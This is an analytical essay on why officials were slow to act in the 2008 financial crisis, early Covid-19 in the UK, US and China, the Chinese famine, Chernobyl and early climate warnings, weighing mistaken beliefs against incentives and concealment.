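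The vote is still useful evidence of what members believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed's struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) concludes that they had not yet grasped the scale of the crisis. Money market funds hold short-term debt and promise savers their money back on demand. Crane Data, a publisher that follows these funds, says officials mistakenly thought AIG threatened the funds more than Lehman did. A run on the funds began within days of Lehman's bankruptcy.

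Once the damage became clear, the committee moved quickly. According to the Federal Reserve transcript of the October meeting, Geithner told colleagues that he expected a recession. The committee had cut the rate to 1 percent by the end of that month, and in December it cut the rate almost to zero. These quick cuts are roughly what we would expect if mistaken forecasts had been holding the committee back, although by October members also had far more reason to fear blame for doing nothing.

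### Why members underestimated the crisis

The sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz blame the way members had learned to think about the economy. They make this argument in *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, an early version of their 2017 article. They used topic modelling, in which software sorts a large body of text into subjects by finding words that tend to occur together. The software might group "subprime", "foreclosure" and "mortgage" without being told that they are related. Researchers can then measure how much of each discussion is about each subject.

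They applied this method to FOMC transcripts from 2000 to 2008 and found that the framework of macroeconomics, the study of the economy as a whole, dominated the committee's conversations. Members discussed the parts of the crisis as separate subjects. A close reading of the transcripts supported both findings. They conclude that macroeconomic theory made it hard for members to connect the housing market, subprime lending and mortgage-backed securities in a single account. As a result, members showed surprisingly little recognition of a serious economic meltdown, even after Lehman collapsed.

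The December 2007 meeting supports part of this argument. Dudley described in detail how mortgage losses could spread through the financial system, but the staff's models could incorporate little of that information, and the staff added it to the forecast as a small manual adjustment.

The claim that members never connected the issues is too strong, because Dudley traced the path from mortgages to CDOs to bank capital, and Mishkin continued it to the wider economy and back to house prices. The agenda may also partly explain the separate subjects. The committee heard a report on markets, then discussed the economy, and then turned to interest rates, mostly in prepared remarks. Software would probably find separate subjects in such a meeting even if every member understood how they were related.

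Training in macroeconomics doesn't explain who saw the danger either. Yellen and Mishkin, both academic macroeconomists, were among the most worried participants in December. Fisher, who was much calmer, said he had spent twenty-one years buying distressed assets on Wall Street. If training in macroeconomics had made people miss financial risk, we would expect Yellen and Mishkin to have been calmer than Fisher.

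Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) studied the years before the crisis in *What Were They Thinking?* and reached a slightly different conclusion, that officials knew about the dangers but were not very concerned. They counted words in every FOMC meeting from 2003 to 2007. Inflation-related terms usually appeared hundreds of times per meeting, but subprime mortgages, CDOs and credit default swaps (a form of insurance against default) rarely came up until 2007.

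The committee discussed housing at length in June 2005. One staff economist warned that house prices might be 20 percent too high, while another argued that rising prices had made mortgages safer. Jack Guynn, then president of the Atlanta Fed, said his supervisors considered parts of the Florida market "an accident waiting to happen". Governor Susan Bies was worried about risky lending, but by the end of the second day she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and a large cushion of capital.

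The Fed also made little use of a recent precedent. In 1998 it had arranged the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge debts and complicated derivatives. One governor called the episode important to study. Yet Golub and colleagues, in their summary on VoxEU, count only two passing mentions of the fund in FOMC meetings between 1999 and 2006.

They attribute the lack of concern partly to a theory that Bernanke and his predecessor, Alan Greenspan, both accepted. According to this theory, central banks can rarely identify a bubble in time, may do harm by bursting it, and can limit the damage afterwards. The mild aftermath of the dot-com crash in 2001 seemed to confirm this. In terms of the waiting rule given earlier, both men thought D, the extra harm caused by delay, was small. But the dot-com bubble had not involved the borrowing and mortgage securities that made the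 2008 crash so destructive.

Golub and colleagues also blame the Fed's routines. Bank supervisors rarely attended FOMC meetings, and members mentioned the supervision division only eight times between 1996 and 2007. These routines kept information from the people who needed it, so the problem was what those people believed, although fixing it would have required changes to the organisation.

They found no evidence of capture by the financial industry, in which officials come to serve the banks' interests. On VoxEU, however, they acknowledge that the Fed may have suffered from "cognitive capture", in which regulators adopt the industry's view of the world. Officials might not notice capture even in themselves, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds.

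In *Stewards of the Market* (2020), Mitchel Abolafia also reads the transcripts as a record of people trying to make sense of events. He argues that assumptions about self-correcting markets held the Fed back until its leaders adopted new ideas. In the December 2007 transcript, for example, Plosser called the banks' losses a "necessary and healthy part of the process toward stabilization", and Fisher feared that a large rate cut would interrupt the adjustment.

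Bernanke had spent years studying the Great Depression and knew a great deal about financial crises. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts* contrasts this expertise with the committee's failure to guard against disaster in 2008. It suggests that his habit of building consensus may have been to blame, and that he might have acted more forcefully if members had argued their cases to him in private and left him to decide. This is speculation, but it illustrates how a committee can act on worse beliefs than some of its members hold.

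### Could the Fed have saved Lehman?

Over the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy, Bernanke, Geithner and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, tried and failed to find a buyer for the bank. The Fed then declined to keep it alive with a loan. The strongest challenge to the idea that the Fed simply misjudged the danger concerns this decision, which the FOMC did not make.

WCBE (2014) reports Bernanke's explanation that the Fed lacked the authority to rescue Lehman. The law allowed emergency loans only against adequate security, and officials have maintained that Lehman did not have enough sound assets to pledge. They say AIG was different because it owned valuable insurance businesses.

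The economist Laurence Ball disputes this. He argues that Lehman had enough collateral for the Fed to rescue it legally, and that politics influenced the decision not to. The rescue of Bear Stearns in March had been unpopular, and another bailout would have been even more unpopular.

The transcript of 16 September gives Ball some support. Hoenig said that letting Lehman fail was "the right thing" because markets had begun to play the Treasury and the Fed. Rosengren called it "a calculated bet" that would look worse if there was a run on money market funds, and people do not usually call something a bet if the law required it. Matthews (2014) likewise concluded in *Fed transcripts* that Bernanke chose to let Lehman fail.

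But Hoenig and Rosengren ran the Federal Reserve Banks of Kansas City and Boston and had not led the weekend's negotiations. Their remarks show how they understood the decision, but Bernanke's reasons may have been different. An official can also believe both that a rescue would be illegal and that not attempting one has advantages.

Bernanke's comments that day fit either account. American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows* quotes him discussing moral hazard, the danger that firms will take more risks if they expect the government to save them. He said the ideal was to have "a well-developed structure" in place before a crisis, with clear rules about when the government would intervene.

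If Bernanke was right about the law, the failure to save Lehman was a problem of institutional capacity, because a better forecast on the Friday would not have given him the power to lend. If Ball is right, incentives played a part, and beliefs may have too. Rosengren's bet looked reasonable only if a run on money market funds was thought unlikely, and officials who had foreseen that run might have accepted the political backlash against a bailout.

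## What official inquiries found about early 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry provides the best record of what British ministers believed in early 2020, since they leave no word-for-word transcripts like those of the FOMC. The inquiry could force them to hand over documents and testify under oath, and its investigation of preparedness alone gathered more than 200 witness statements. Its chair, Heather Hallett, published the report on preparedness (Module 1) in July 2024 and the report on political decisions (Module 2) in November 2025.

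Her verdict on all four UK governments was "too little, too late". Most of her findings about spring 2020 point to mistaken beliefs, but her findings about the autumn are much harder to explain that way.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

In 2019 many people in the UK and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Hallett (2024), in her *Module 1 report*, concluded that it had prepared for the wrong one. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it once Covid-19 arrived. Planners had also neglected the means to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale.

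Nobody had planned for a lockdown either. UnHerd reports that the former chancellor George Osborne told the inquiry that no one had thought of a lockdown before China tried it, so the Treasury had no reason to prepare for one. Mark Woolhouse, the Edinburgh epidemiologist, called lockdown "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

Hallett blamed "groupthink" among advisers, who had too little freedom to dissent and too little challenge from outside. Ministers heard a narrow range of opinion and did not question it enough. Her use of the term is looser than Bénabou's, in which people deny bad news because the truth would hurt. Hallett describes experts who shared an assumption about influenza but had no obvious stake in its being true. She did see an incentive problem in the budget, since preparation costs money now for a pandemic that may never come.

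### Why February was lost

Because testing was limited and surveillance was weak, ministers could not see how far the virus had spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. The next day, according to BBC News, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, was working out a new strategy with him and a few staff. The government issued its distancing advice two days later. Such a quick change suggests that missing data had delayed the government's response.

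In *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, the BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, reports the finding that containment had failed by 12 March, but that experts had not advised a change because they too did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Chris Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment, and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization. He may have trusted its judgment, or he may have been reluctant to act alone, which would be closer to an incentive problem than a reasoning failure.

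However, missing data can't explain everything, because ministers already knew about the 80 percent worst case. *COVID*, an article on the UK's preparedness, links the planning behind that scenario to Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. Hallett found that all four governments still seriously failed to appreciate the risk. She thought the warning signs were there once scientists realised that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread beyond the country.

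Johnson's own misjudgment had several causes. Ireland (2025), in *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*, quotes Hallett's view that he was too optimistic, was busy with other priorities and had received misleading reassurances. His staff also sent him no information about the virus from 14 to 24 February, according to evidence described in openDemocracy's *Boris Johnson took no Covid updates during February 2020 half-term break*. Martin Reynolds, who ran his private office, could not recall why. This would be strategic ignorance if Johnson had asked not to be told, but the evidence reported from the hearing does not show that he did.

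Matt Hancock, the health secretary, gave assurances that the Department of Health and Social Care was ready. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett called these assurances "unjustified" and criticised Chris Wormald, the department's most senior official, for failing to correct them. Hancock had an obvious motive to say his department was ready, but he may have believed it, given how many outsiders did. Either way, the prime minister formed a false belief, and the remedy was to have somebody outside the department check its plans.

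The government also never told SAGE clearly what it was trying to achieve. Scientists could estimate how many lives a policy would save, but ministers had to decide how much disruption was justified to save them. Until they did, there was no threshold at which the scientists' estimates would trigger action. Ministers made this worse by claiming to be "following the science", which suggested that SAGE was making the decisions. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) quotes Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, as saying that officials later became better at asking questions.

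Hallett also found that the centre of the UK government had a "toxic and chaotic culture" and largely bypassed the Cabinet. It is less clear how much delay this caused. The Welsh Cabinet took part fully and mostly decided by consensus, yet Wales was slow too. Relying on London to lead could excuse the Welsh government's slowness in February, but not in the autumn.

### The autumn test

By September 2020, governments had far better data, more tests and a much better understanding of the virus. Scientists had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic. If ignorance had been the main cause of delay in the spring, we would expect governments to act faster in the autumn.

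On 21 September SAGE advised ministers to consider a "circuit breaker", a short, strict lockdown to interrupt the spread, but Johnson rejected the idea. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reproduces part of the inquiry's findings, reports that he repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions during September and October. He settled for measures such as the "rule of six", a limit on the size of gatherings, which SAGE had warned was unlikely to work. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, more than six weeks after SAGE's advice. Hallett concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown and might have prevented it. She called the repetition of the spring's failings "inexcusable".

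Scientific disagreement does not easily explain the delay. In September 2020, Johnson met scientists who opposed the official approach. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he wrote that he had heard nothing compelling enough to change course and that the meeting gave him "further confidence in the scientific advice". He wrote this three years later, so it may not accurately reflect what he thought at the time, but he had little reason to invent it, since it makes his refusal harder to defend.

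There are other possible explanations. The first lockdown had been very damaging, and many Conservative MPs opposed a second. Johnson could have thought that a circuit breaker would only postpone infections, since no vaccine had been approved. Or he may have hoped that weaker measures would be enough despite SAGE's warning, which would be miscalibration and perhaps motivated belief. The inquiry's findings do not distinguish between these explanations, but they show that good data and clear advice were not enough to produce fast action.

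The other UK governments had access to the same science but responded differently. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but waited until 23 October to begin a two-week "firebreak". In Northern Ireland, a divided Executive introduced a four-week circuit breaker after advisers had asked for six. It later extended the restrictions by a week, let them lapse for a week, during which cases rose by 25 percent, and then brought them back.

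In December 2020 all four UK governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while the more transmissible Alpha variant spread. They did better in 2021, when they delayed reopening because of the Delta variant. They had learned from experience, but vaccines had also made delay more useful, because each extra week gave time to vaccinate more people.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The inquiry's best-known estimate is that an earlier lockdown might have prevented 23,000 deaths. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London simulated the epidemic with earlier restrictions and got 48 percent fewer deaths. The inquiry then calculated the 23,000 figure by subtracting the simulated deaths from the actual ones.

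Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that this treated a simulation as a fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation partly agreed. Its head, Ed Humpherson, said in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the executive summary was wrong to claim that modelling had "established" what would have happened.

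Others point out that people had changed their behaviour before the legal order, so the order deserves less credit than it gets. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, inferred from death records that fatal infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March. This objection matters more in light of Humpherson's letter, which says Ferguson confirmed to him that the simulation brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March, so the 23,000 is an estimate for both together, not for the legal order alone.

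In the simulation, the distancing advice begins on 9 March, four days before the true scale of the outbreak became clear. To act then, the government would have had to rely on the growth rate, its modellers' warnings and the news from Italy. Missing data may therefore account for more of the 23,000 deaths than the inquiry's summary implies.

The estimate assumes that the advice of 16 March also came earlier, which makes it harder to explain why the figure is 48 percent and not the 80 percent implied by a three-day doubling time. Growth may already have been slowing because people had begun to take precautions, or earlier restrictions might have done less to protect care homes.

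In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded that "established" was too definitive. But he said that Hallett's conclusion rested on all the evidence and that the model only illustrated it. She had accepted a consensus among witnesses that lockdown should have come a week earlier. One witness, writing on allAfrica, confirms that this was the majority view and adds that Hancock favoured three weeks earlier. That agreement is reassuring, but the witnesses all knew how the first wave had turned out, so hindsight may have biased them.

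A more basic objection is that lockdown did more harm than good. A critic in UnHerd (2025) complains that Hallett ignored economists' studies finding that the harms far exceeded the benefits. She replied to such criticism in general terms, saying that no government could have accepted the number of deaths its advisers were predicting by mid-March. The critic's argument supports avoiding lockdown altogether more than it supports delay, because a late lockdown still does most of the harm and may have to last longer.

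### What the government changed

The UK Government (2026) responded to Module 2 on 25 March 2026 and broadly agreed with its recommendations. It said it had already changed its crisis guidance to favour two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, and had arranged for scientific advisers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to observe SAGE from the start of an emergency. It also promised to widen the pool of experts. It declined to legally require assessments of effects on children's rights, arguing that the assessments could become mechanical.

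These changes should help information reach ministers, which was a problem in February 2020, but they would do less about a prime minister who rejects clear advice. Hallett's first report had also proposed an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness, which she called her most important recommendation. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, reports that ministers avoided committing to it. Such a body could have challenged a department's claims that the country was ready, without depending on that department.

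### How mandates shape the findings

An inquiry can compare what people said at the time with what they say now, and ask them under oath to explain the difference. It is less able to establish motives, because few ministers will testify that they put their careers first. Johnson set the UK inquiry's terms of reference, though he accepted all of Hallett's proposed changes and her findings were critical of him. Under those terms, her task was to examine the response and learn lessons, which encourages recommendations about committees, advice and planning. The witness on allAfrica heard surprisingly little about how the country could have managed without lockdowns.

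The World Health Organization set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response at the request of member states. It was led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, and could not compel governments to give evidence. Its May 2021 report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, called February 2020 a "lost month", a phrase Hallett used four years later. The panel thought the WHO could have declared an emergency about a week sooner, and it wanted faster international warnings. But it found that most governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration of 30 January. Officials in Wuhan had suppressed early information, but by February every government had been warned, and only some acted.

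The choice of investigator affected the findings more clearly in the United States, which has had no national inquiry as broad as the UK's. When Democrats controlled the House of Representatives, its coronavirus subcommittee concentrated on political interference with health officials. Under the Republicans, its successor gave much more attention to the origin of the virus and the harm done by lockdowns and school closures.

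### What American officials said in private and in public

The most revealing American evidence came from the journalist Bob Woodward, who recorded his interviews with President Donald Trump for the book *Rage* (2020). On 7 February 2020 Trump told him that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu. On 26 February Trump told the public that the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero". He explained the difference to Woodward on 19 March, saying that he "wanted to always play it down" because he did not want to create a panic.

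The recordings are better evidence of why Trump misled the public than of why his government was slow. Private alarm and public calm are what we would expect if incentives were the problem, but he could have known that the virus was deadly and still believed that his restrictions on travel from China would keep it out. The interview of 7 February shows how dangerous he thought the disease could be to those who caught it, but not how many Americans he expected to catch it.

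On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who led the response to respiratory diseases at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters that the virus would spread in American communities and that only the timing was uncertain. She said she had warned her family that morning to prepare for serious disruption. The same day, Larry Kudlow, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on television that the country had contained the virus.

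Share prices fell after Messonnier's warning, and Trump was reportedly furious. The next day he put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response. Trump announced national distancing guidelines on 16 March, 20 days after the warning. Faulty CDC test kits had left American officials short of data too, so Kudlow's optimism was not absurd if judged only by confirmed cases. But the White House had been warned, and other officials had seen that a public warning could anger the president.

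## Information held back inside governments

Leaders who react angrily to bad news, as Trump reportedly did to Nancy Messonnier's warning, tend to receive less of it. They may then act on false beliefs about the situation that they helped to create.

Suppose a city's health chief learns of a cluster of strange pneumonia cases and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will become an epidemic. If he reports it, his superiors will blame him for the disruption, and he loses 10 units. If he keeps quiet, he loses 30 units if the epidemic comes, so his expected loss is 20 percent of 30, or 6. He therefore keeps quiet, and would report the cluster only if he thought the chance of an epidemic was above 10/30, or about 33 percent. The national health minister might have acted at 10 percent, but she never hears about the cluster.

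The problem gets worse when a report has to pass through several offices. If each of three officials passes on bad news 70 percent of the time, only about a third of it reaches the top.

Subordinates may distort information even if nobody minds bad news. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled workers whose bosses judge them subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who has a rough estimate of some quantity and wants a worker to produce a better one. If she will never learn the true answer, she can only reward him for coming close to her own estimate. This works while he doesn't know her estimate, because studying the problem is then his best way to guess it. But if he finds out that she expects about 100 infections, he does better by reporting something near 100 than by reporting the 1,000 he found.

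A boss who understood this would discount what she heard. She would learn less than she could have but would not be systematically misled. Real leaders are often less careful. Overcoming Bias points out that they also tend to announce their opinions, although a boss in the model should hide hers as long as possible.

### Famine and the free press

The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed between 16 and 30 million people, shows how much harm false reporting inside a government can do. Mao Zedong had launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for very rapid industrial and agricultural growth, and officials who urged caution lost their posts. Others competed to report implausibly large harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) compared reported with actual grain output in 22 provinces in 1958 and found that all of them had exaggerated,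 from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

Fan and colleagues inferred who knew about the famine from decisions about grain. The central government in Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to the villages. By 1959, provincial officials were selling back more where the famine was worse. The central government did not begin to take less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961, when more than 15 million people had died.

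China's leaders might have moved grain this way even if they knew about the famine, because they cared more about feeding the cities and exporting grain. But Mao had also proposed sowing less grain, and the sown area fell by about 10 percent in 1959. It is hard to see why he would want that during a famine unless he believed the surplus was real.

The economist Amartya Sen argues that elections and a free press prevent famines in two ways. Sen (1996), in *Freedom Favors Development*, observes that famines never kill the rulers, so a government that faces no voters or critics loses little by letting one happen. Reporters also uncover early signs of hunger that officials would prefer to hide. Mao acknowledged the second point in 1962, when he told party officials that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

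*Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Between 1979–81 and 1983–84, food production fell by 17 percent in Botswana and 38 percent in Zimbabwe without a famine in either. Sudan and Ethiopia had major famines after falls of only 11 or 12 percent. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges Sen's claim, citing the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967.

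Even if Sen is right, we can't tell from the pattern how much of the benefit comes from better information and how much from fear of voters. He also says democracies do best with disasters that are easy to understand, and an epidemic is not easy to understand in its first weeks.

### From SARS to Wuhan

Chinese officials had earlier played down SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, for months after it appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the health minister admitted. Later that month the Communist Party dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and the official count of cases in the city jumped from 37 to 339.

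The government then built a computer system that let hospitals bypass the hierarchy. From 2004 they could enter suspicious cases and alert Beijing within hours. Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), told South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* that the reporting and warning system cost 730 million yuan and had done well against bird flu and plague. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill for an imported infection.

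Officials in Wuhan bypassed the system that December. A New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald explains that hospitals also answered to party bureaucracies and were used to consulting local health officials before reporting anything embarrassing. By 30 December the city's disease control offices had counted 25 cases of unexplained pneumonia. Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, learned of the outbreak that day from information circulating online, where someone had leaked two of the city's internal directives.

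On 2 January national television broadcast the punishment of eight doctors for "rumor-mongering". The next day Wuhan's health commission began counting only patients who had visited a particular seafood market or had close contact with a patient who had. Doctors also needed officials' approval to report a case. China CDC registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals around the country.

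From 11 January, Wuhan announced each day that it had no new cases. According to *Wuhan officials tried to cover up covid-19*, Xu Jianguo, who led the first team of national experts, predicted that the epidemic would end if there were no new cases the following week. Officials who wanted to announce no new cases were likely to find none, so their reports were very weak evidence that there were none. Xu apparently took the reports at face value.

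Concealment was only part of the problem. Shao Yiming, a virologist at China CDC, thought Wuhan's leaders had expected the outbreak to fizzle out as bird flu had. Swaine (2020) notes that the first expert teams from Beijing also failed to see how serious it was. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026), the political scientist Dali Yang argues that by the turn of the year officials and experts had plenty of clinical and genetic data but gave too much weight to the market and too little to the possibility that people were infecting one another. This mistake was miscalibration, though the city's narrow criteria made it harder to correct.

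### What Beijing kept to itself

The central government knew much more by the middle of January. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) describes internal documents that the Associated Press obtained. A case in Thailand on 13 January had alarmed Beijing. The next day Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo of the call, he described the outbreak as the most severe challenge since SARS and called on every locality to prepare for a pandemic.

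On 15 January China CDC privately began its highest level of emergency response. The same day Li Qun, whom it had just appointed to lead a group planning the response, told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. President Xi Jinping did not warn the public until 20 January. In the meantime, Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of people and millions began travelling for the Lunar New Year.

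The memo shows that national officials took the danger seriously, though it describes human-to-human transmission only as "possible". It mentions instructions from Xi without recording what they were, so we cannot tell exactly what he believed. The memo does not explain why officials stayed silent, but Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, guessed that leaders wanted stability before their big political meetings in March.

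Some health experts defended the delay. Ray Yip, who used to run the American CDC's office in China, thought officials were "doing the right thing" in private, and others warned that a false alarm would have damaged the government's credibility. Officials were distributing test kits and opening fever clinics, but they couldn't persuade families to cancel their holiday travel while keeping their instructions secret.

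National officials also held back the virus's genome, which laboratories abroad needed to identify cases. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that a team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the genome by 2 January, but the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. The commission later said it wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and make sure the results were consistent. Scientists in Thailand found a new coronavirus in a traveller but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai published the genome on 11 January, and the government laboratories published theirs a day later.

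Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, defended himself by saying that the national rules allowed him to disclose information only after receiving authorisation. Local officials therefore withheld information partly because they were obeying those rules, although his defence does not cover the narrow case criteria or the pressure on doctors.

### How much earlier action would have achieved

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) estimated how delay affected the epidemic within China in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*. They simulated the epidemic in 340 cities, using phone location data to estimate people's movements. They started with five infections in Wuhan on 1 December and assumed that each infected person would infect an average of 2.2 others before controls began. Then they moved China's travel restrictions, case isolation and social distancing to earlier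 dates.

In simulations, acting one week earlier reduced cases by 66 percent, two weeks earlier by 86 percent, and three weeks earlier by 95 percent. For one week, the middle half of the simulations gave reductions of 50 to 82 percent. A 66 percent reduction implies that cases were doubling about every four and a half days. In Europe, cases later doubled about every three days.

The model relied on early data about patients with symptoms, so it may have missed many mild infections. Lai and colleagues could not rule out that the weather contributed to the decline in cases. They also changed the timing of the whole package of measures, and an earlier public warning would have changed much less.

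The dates help show which of these gains were realistic. The lockdown of Wuhan began on 23 January, so acting a week earlier would have meant 16 January, two days after Ma's teleconference. Beijing could perhaps have done that with what it already knew. Acting two weeks earlier would have meant 9 January, which would probably have required honest reporting from Wuhan. Acting three weeks earlier would have meant 2 January, when only a few dozen cases were known and hardly any government would have closed a city of 11 million people. The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how slow China was.

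These estimates cover only cases in China, not the later delays by governments that had already been warned.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident also involved false local reports and silence from the central government. After a reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, the plant's managers told Moscow that it was intact and passed on readings from instruments that could not measure the true radiation levels. Within a day, a government commission at the site had learned how serious the accident was. It evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion.

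False local reports misled Moscow for hours after the Chernobyl accident, but Moscow's own secrecy kept the public uninformed for days. Moscow announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not address the country about the accident until 14 May.

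Information had also failed to reach people lower down. Tests at another plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew this, but nobody had properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. Encouraging subordinates to speak up would not have solved that problem.

### Withheld reports in democracies

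Democracies have their own versions of this problem, such as the British government's assurances about its readiness for Covid-19. In a different kind of case, the officials who wrote up Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, concluded in 2017 that the country's plans could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. They also raised concerns about social care. The government did not publish their report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a leaked copy.

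Ministers had taken part in the exercise, so they already knew about the gaps it exposed. Withholding the report from the public spared them pressure from care homes, journalists and opposition MPs, who could have used it to ask what the government was doing about those gaps. Sen thinks a free press changes governments' incentives through this kind of pressure. It is uncertain how much publishing the report would have helped in 2020, because publicity about an influenza exercise might have led to more planning for influenza.

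In the United States, the White House edited the reports of government climate scientists. Philip Cooney, a former oil industry lobbyist who was chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, altered drafts in 2002 and 2003 to make the science look less certain. The House oversight committee later counted at least 294 edits in which Cooney and his colleagues had exaggerated the uncertainties or played down the human role in warming, all in a single strategic plan. The scientists had reported honestly and officials near the top distorted their work, so better reporting from below would not have helped. The edits could confuse the public and Congress, although the underlying research was available elsewhere.

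### Whose failure, and which remedy

Beijing's delay before 14 January looks like a failure of belief, since national officials ordered preparations within a day of learning about the Thai case. But they had lacked the information because officials in Wuhan had reasons to hide it. Whether the cause was epistemic or a matter of incentives depends on who counts as "the people deciding". The cause was ignorance if that means only the national leadership, but incentives also contributed if it includes the officials who decided what to report. *Wuhan*, Ran's review of Yang's book on the outbreak, describes Yang's explanation as a mixture of political structure, bureaucratic process and cognitive biases.

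Another channel around the hierarchy would probably not have got the information to Beijing, because China already had one and the people who were supposed to use it still depended on local officials. The warnings that did reach Beijing came from leaks, from foreign laboratories, and from Hong Kong experts, whose careers did not depend on Wuhan's leaders.

Protecting people who report looks more promising. In the example of the city health chief, reducing the harm he would suffer by reporting from 10 to 2 lowers his threshold from 33 percent to about 7 percent, so he would report the cluster. Wuhan's doctors were already trying to raise the alarm, and with protection they might have used the reporting system as its designers intended. Protection would have done less to correct the experts' fixation on the market, although more case reports would have made that fixation harder to sustain.

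Changing the penalties could also work. Doubling the health chief's loss from concealment to 60 lowers his threshold to 17 percent, which is just enough. However, Beijing dismissed the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei after the outbreak became a disaster. If officials expect to lose their jobs over any serious outbreak, honest or not, they may as well hide it and hope it fades. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes Prendergast's conclusion by showing that a well-designed contract can make a worker both diligent and honest. But a local official has no contract he could enforce against the party.

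Yang argues that after 2020 China's leaders focused on technical and legal fixes and did little to change these political incentives. China did not pass the two most important new laws until 2025.

None of these remedies would have ended Beijing's silence between 14 and 20 January, because the leadership already had the information. Ending the silence required someone willing to publish without permission, as Zhang had done with the genome. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the day after he published it.

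## What was known about climate change, and when

Secrecy explains much of what went wrong in Wuhan but little of the slow response to climate change. Scientists published most of the important findings as they made them, and the White House released the first official warning.

### Sixty years of warnings

In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers forecast that burning fossil fuels would raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by 14 to 30 percent by 2000. The actual rise was 15.5 percent, according to Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015). The advisers knew much less about what the extra carbon dioxide would do. The appendix to their report proposed research into scattering reflective particles on the sea to cool the planet, but did not mention burning less fuel.

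Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, sent Carter a memo about carbon dioxide in July 1977. The climate history website All Our Yesterdays notes that Carter was then trying to produce more liquid fuel from coal, to protect the country from oil price shocks. James Schlesinger, his energy adviser, thought the policy implications were still too uncertain to involve the president. That was a defensible reason to wait as long as somebody was reducing the uncertainty, and in 1979 Press asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the evidence.

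In July 1979, nine scientists met under the meteorologist Jule Charney. The more realistic climate models predicted 2 to 3.5°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues gave a wider range of about 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C. They searched for overlooked effects that could make the warming negligible and found none.

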